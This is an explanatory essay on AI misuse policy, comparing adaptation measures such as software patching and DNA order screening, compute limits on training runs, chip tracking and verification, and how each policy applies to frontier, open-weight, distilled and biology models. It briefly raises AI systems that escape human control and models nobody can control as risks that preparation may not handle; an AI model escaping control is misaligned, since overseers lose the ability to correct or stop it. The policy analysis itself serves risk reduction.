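In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that trying to keep a fixed capability away from criminals indefinitely would be both ineffective and oppressive. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into the models.

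Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which she took to mean that the buffer for that capability had begun. Better forecasting makes the buffer longer by starting it earlier. Delaying open release also extends it, so she supports temporary restrictions, but she objects to making them the main defence for more than a couple of years.

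Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of preparation adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter someone from attacking a power grid, repaired software might defeat the attack, and backup generators could keep hospitals running if the power failed.

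To repair software before attackers can exploit it, a developer or government agency uses a new model to search widely used programs for flaws, then reports each one privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the fix, preferably before attackers have a comparable model. Publishing a fix can reveal where the flaw was, which makes slow installation more dangerous. Toner therefore suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure to change their security practices, as well as building better defensive tools.

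Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, checking who the customer is, and having an expert review anything suspicious. Screening can work even if the customer's instructions came from a model that nobody controls. But it has to cover nearly every supplier, because a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't screen. A search for known sequences may also miss a new design that works in a similar way. Toner's example of a screening rule comes from the revoked 2023 executive order. Her other suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity.

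There is little evidence of how well such measures would work against people using AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) proposes a way to measure what AI companies add to society's defences and applies it to one illustrative case.

Preparation may also be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, whereas open-weight models have recently matched the cyber skills of frontier models within months. Toner concedes that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could overwhelm any preparation. She is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

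### Stopping dangerous training runs

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI worries that governments may one day decide to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after modification. A frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent developers from training catastrophically dangerous models.

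He describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as factories produce them. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps scattered chips train a model together, because such research would make the compute limit less effective. People could keep using existing models.

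An illustrative calculation shows why the agreement would need to restrict research. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Grok 4, and a cluster of 16 H100s is small enough to escape monitoring. In a year, those chips perform about 2 × 10²³ useful operations, so the compute needed would have to fall 2,500-fold before they could train such a model. The number of years this takes is

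ln 2,500 ÷ ln s

where s is the yearly factor for software progress. The answer is about seven years if s is 3, and 3.4 years if it is 10. The slower rate is more realistic here, because under a successful ban there would be no dangerous model to distil. If research restrictions held s to 1.3, the limit would last about 30 years. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

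The plan assumes that dangerous models need large clusters, that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, and that the United States and China would both accept intrusive inspection. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the two Cold War powers inspected each other's nuclear sites, but admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept such measures today. For now, he recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and pursue talks between the United States and China. These steps would keep the plan possible, with what he considers relatively small downsides.

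Carrying out the full plan would have much greater drawbacks. Governments might have to interview researchers regularly about their work. If they couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off and lose the benefits of existing models. In extreme cases, enforcement could mean using military force against a country that broke the rules.

Verification is also immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. They expect it to be hard to prove that known chips are not secretly contributing to a large training run. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military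 confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less of one for running a copy.

Such controls would also concentrate power. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services, which would make them more dependent on a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Tse and colleagues, by contrast, count the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies among the main benefits of open weights. Officials could also abuse the controls to favour allies or obstruct critics. According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration was already regularly preventing frontier releases in August 2026, on criteria it had not specified. Barnett argues that governments should still act early because nobody can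 identify the point of no return in advance, so those that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

### Four models under each policy

The policies differ most clearly when applied to the same models.

| Model | Rule for large developers | Capability threshold | Preparation | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | Covers its developer during training and internal use | Applies once tests find the capability | Can begin if the developer shares what it finds | Stops the run before it starts |
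| Open-weight equivalent, months later | Covers its developer only if it is large enough and within the law's reach | Can block publication but cannot recall the weights | Defences need to be ready | May miss a follower that uses less compute |
| Small distilled model | Covers the teacher's developer but often not the student's | Applies only if someone tests the student | The same defences work | Probably misses the student |
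| Specialised biology model | Probably misses it | Needs a test designed for biology | DNA screening may stop the order | Probably misses it |

For the unreleased model, only a compute limit applies before the capability exists, and it applies whether or not the model would have been dangerous. A company-based rule allows the training run but can require testing during it, before the developer gives its own staff or agents access to the model.

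The original developer may have no influence over an equally capable open-weight model that appears later. A compute limit might not stop that model either, since followers such as Moonshot seem to have come close to frontier models with far less training compute. A legal capability threshold could still apply to the open-weight model's developer before it publishes the weights. After that, some control would remain over the companies that run the model for others, because the largest models need data-centre hardware. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could verify customers' identities and shut down models that are causing harm.

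That control largely disappears with a small distilled model that runs on a home computer. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards when a model runs on local hardware. The best time to intervene is earlier, while the student's developer is still collecting the teacher's answers. A rule for large developers could require them to look for accounts that extract answers on a huge scale, as Anthropic says it found with MiniMax. This wouldn't work if the teacher is an open-weight model, because there would be no accounts to monitor.

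A specialised biology model could escape all the broader rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counts only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company that spent $1 billion on protein design could fall outside it. Barnett's plan would allow training runs that are small or limited to safe subjects, and a run the size of AlphaFold's costs about $200. A capability rule could cover such a model if universities and research funders required a biological risk assessment before publication. This would work only if researchers recognised the danger, so controls on DNA orders would still be needed for the models they missed.

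### Combining the rules in sequence

Few of these writers rely on a single policy. Pilz and colleagues would oversee the largest developers first, use the findings to build defences, and limit the spread of a capability if those defences would be inadequate or too intrusive. Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous capabilities spread.

Reporting by large developers could give defenders more time. Suppose a developer discovers a new cyber capability and tells the government three months before releasing the model. If an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after that release, defenders have seven to ten months to prepare. The extra delay they need is

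time to build the defence − time until others have the capability

If software companies and their customers can install the necessary fixes within six months, no extra delay is needed. If the defence is a new medical treatment that takes 18 months, the shortfall is 8 to 11 months. A capability threshold could cover that period by stopping developers of any size from publishing equivalent models until the treatment is ready. One company couldn't create the delay alone, because others might develop the capability independently. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect pauses in development to work only while few organisations have the capability.

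Limits on training are harder to fit into this sequence, because governments must impose them before anyone can measure the danger. Governments can track chips and require developers to report while still preparing for a capability to spread. Restricting research conflicts with that preparation much more, because it would also slow the development of better defensive models. The argument for accepting that delay is weakest for hacking, where defenders can repair software and recover from many attacks. It is stronger for an engineered pathogen with no available treatment or a model that nobody can control, because a government that waited to see whether its defences worked might be unable to reverse even one failure.
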